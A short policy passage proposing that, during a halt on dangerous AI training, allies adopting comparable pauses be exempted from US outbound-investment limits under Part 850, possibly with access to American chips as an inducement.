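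An exemption for countries with comparable limits would reduce the conflict. Part 850 already has a weaker version, which lets the Treasury Secretary exempt some deals involving a country that addresses similar risks. During a halt, an ally could keep its American investors and staff by adopting its own pause, and the United States could perhaps offer American chips as a further inducement. The standard for comparable limits would have to cover little besides dangerous training, because an ally can agree to pause a training run much sooner than it can change its labour law.
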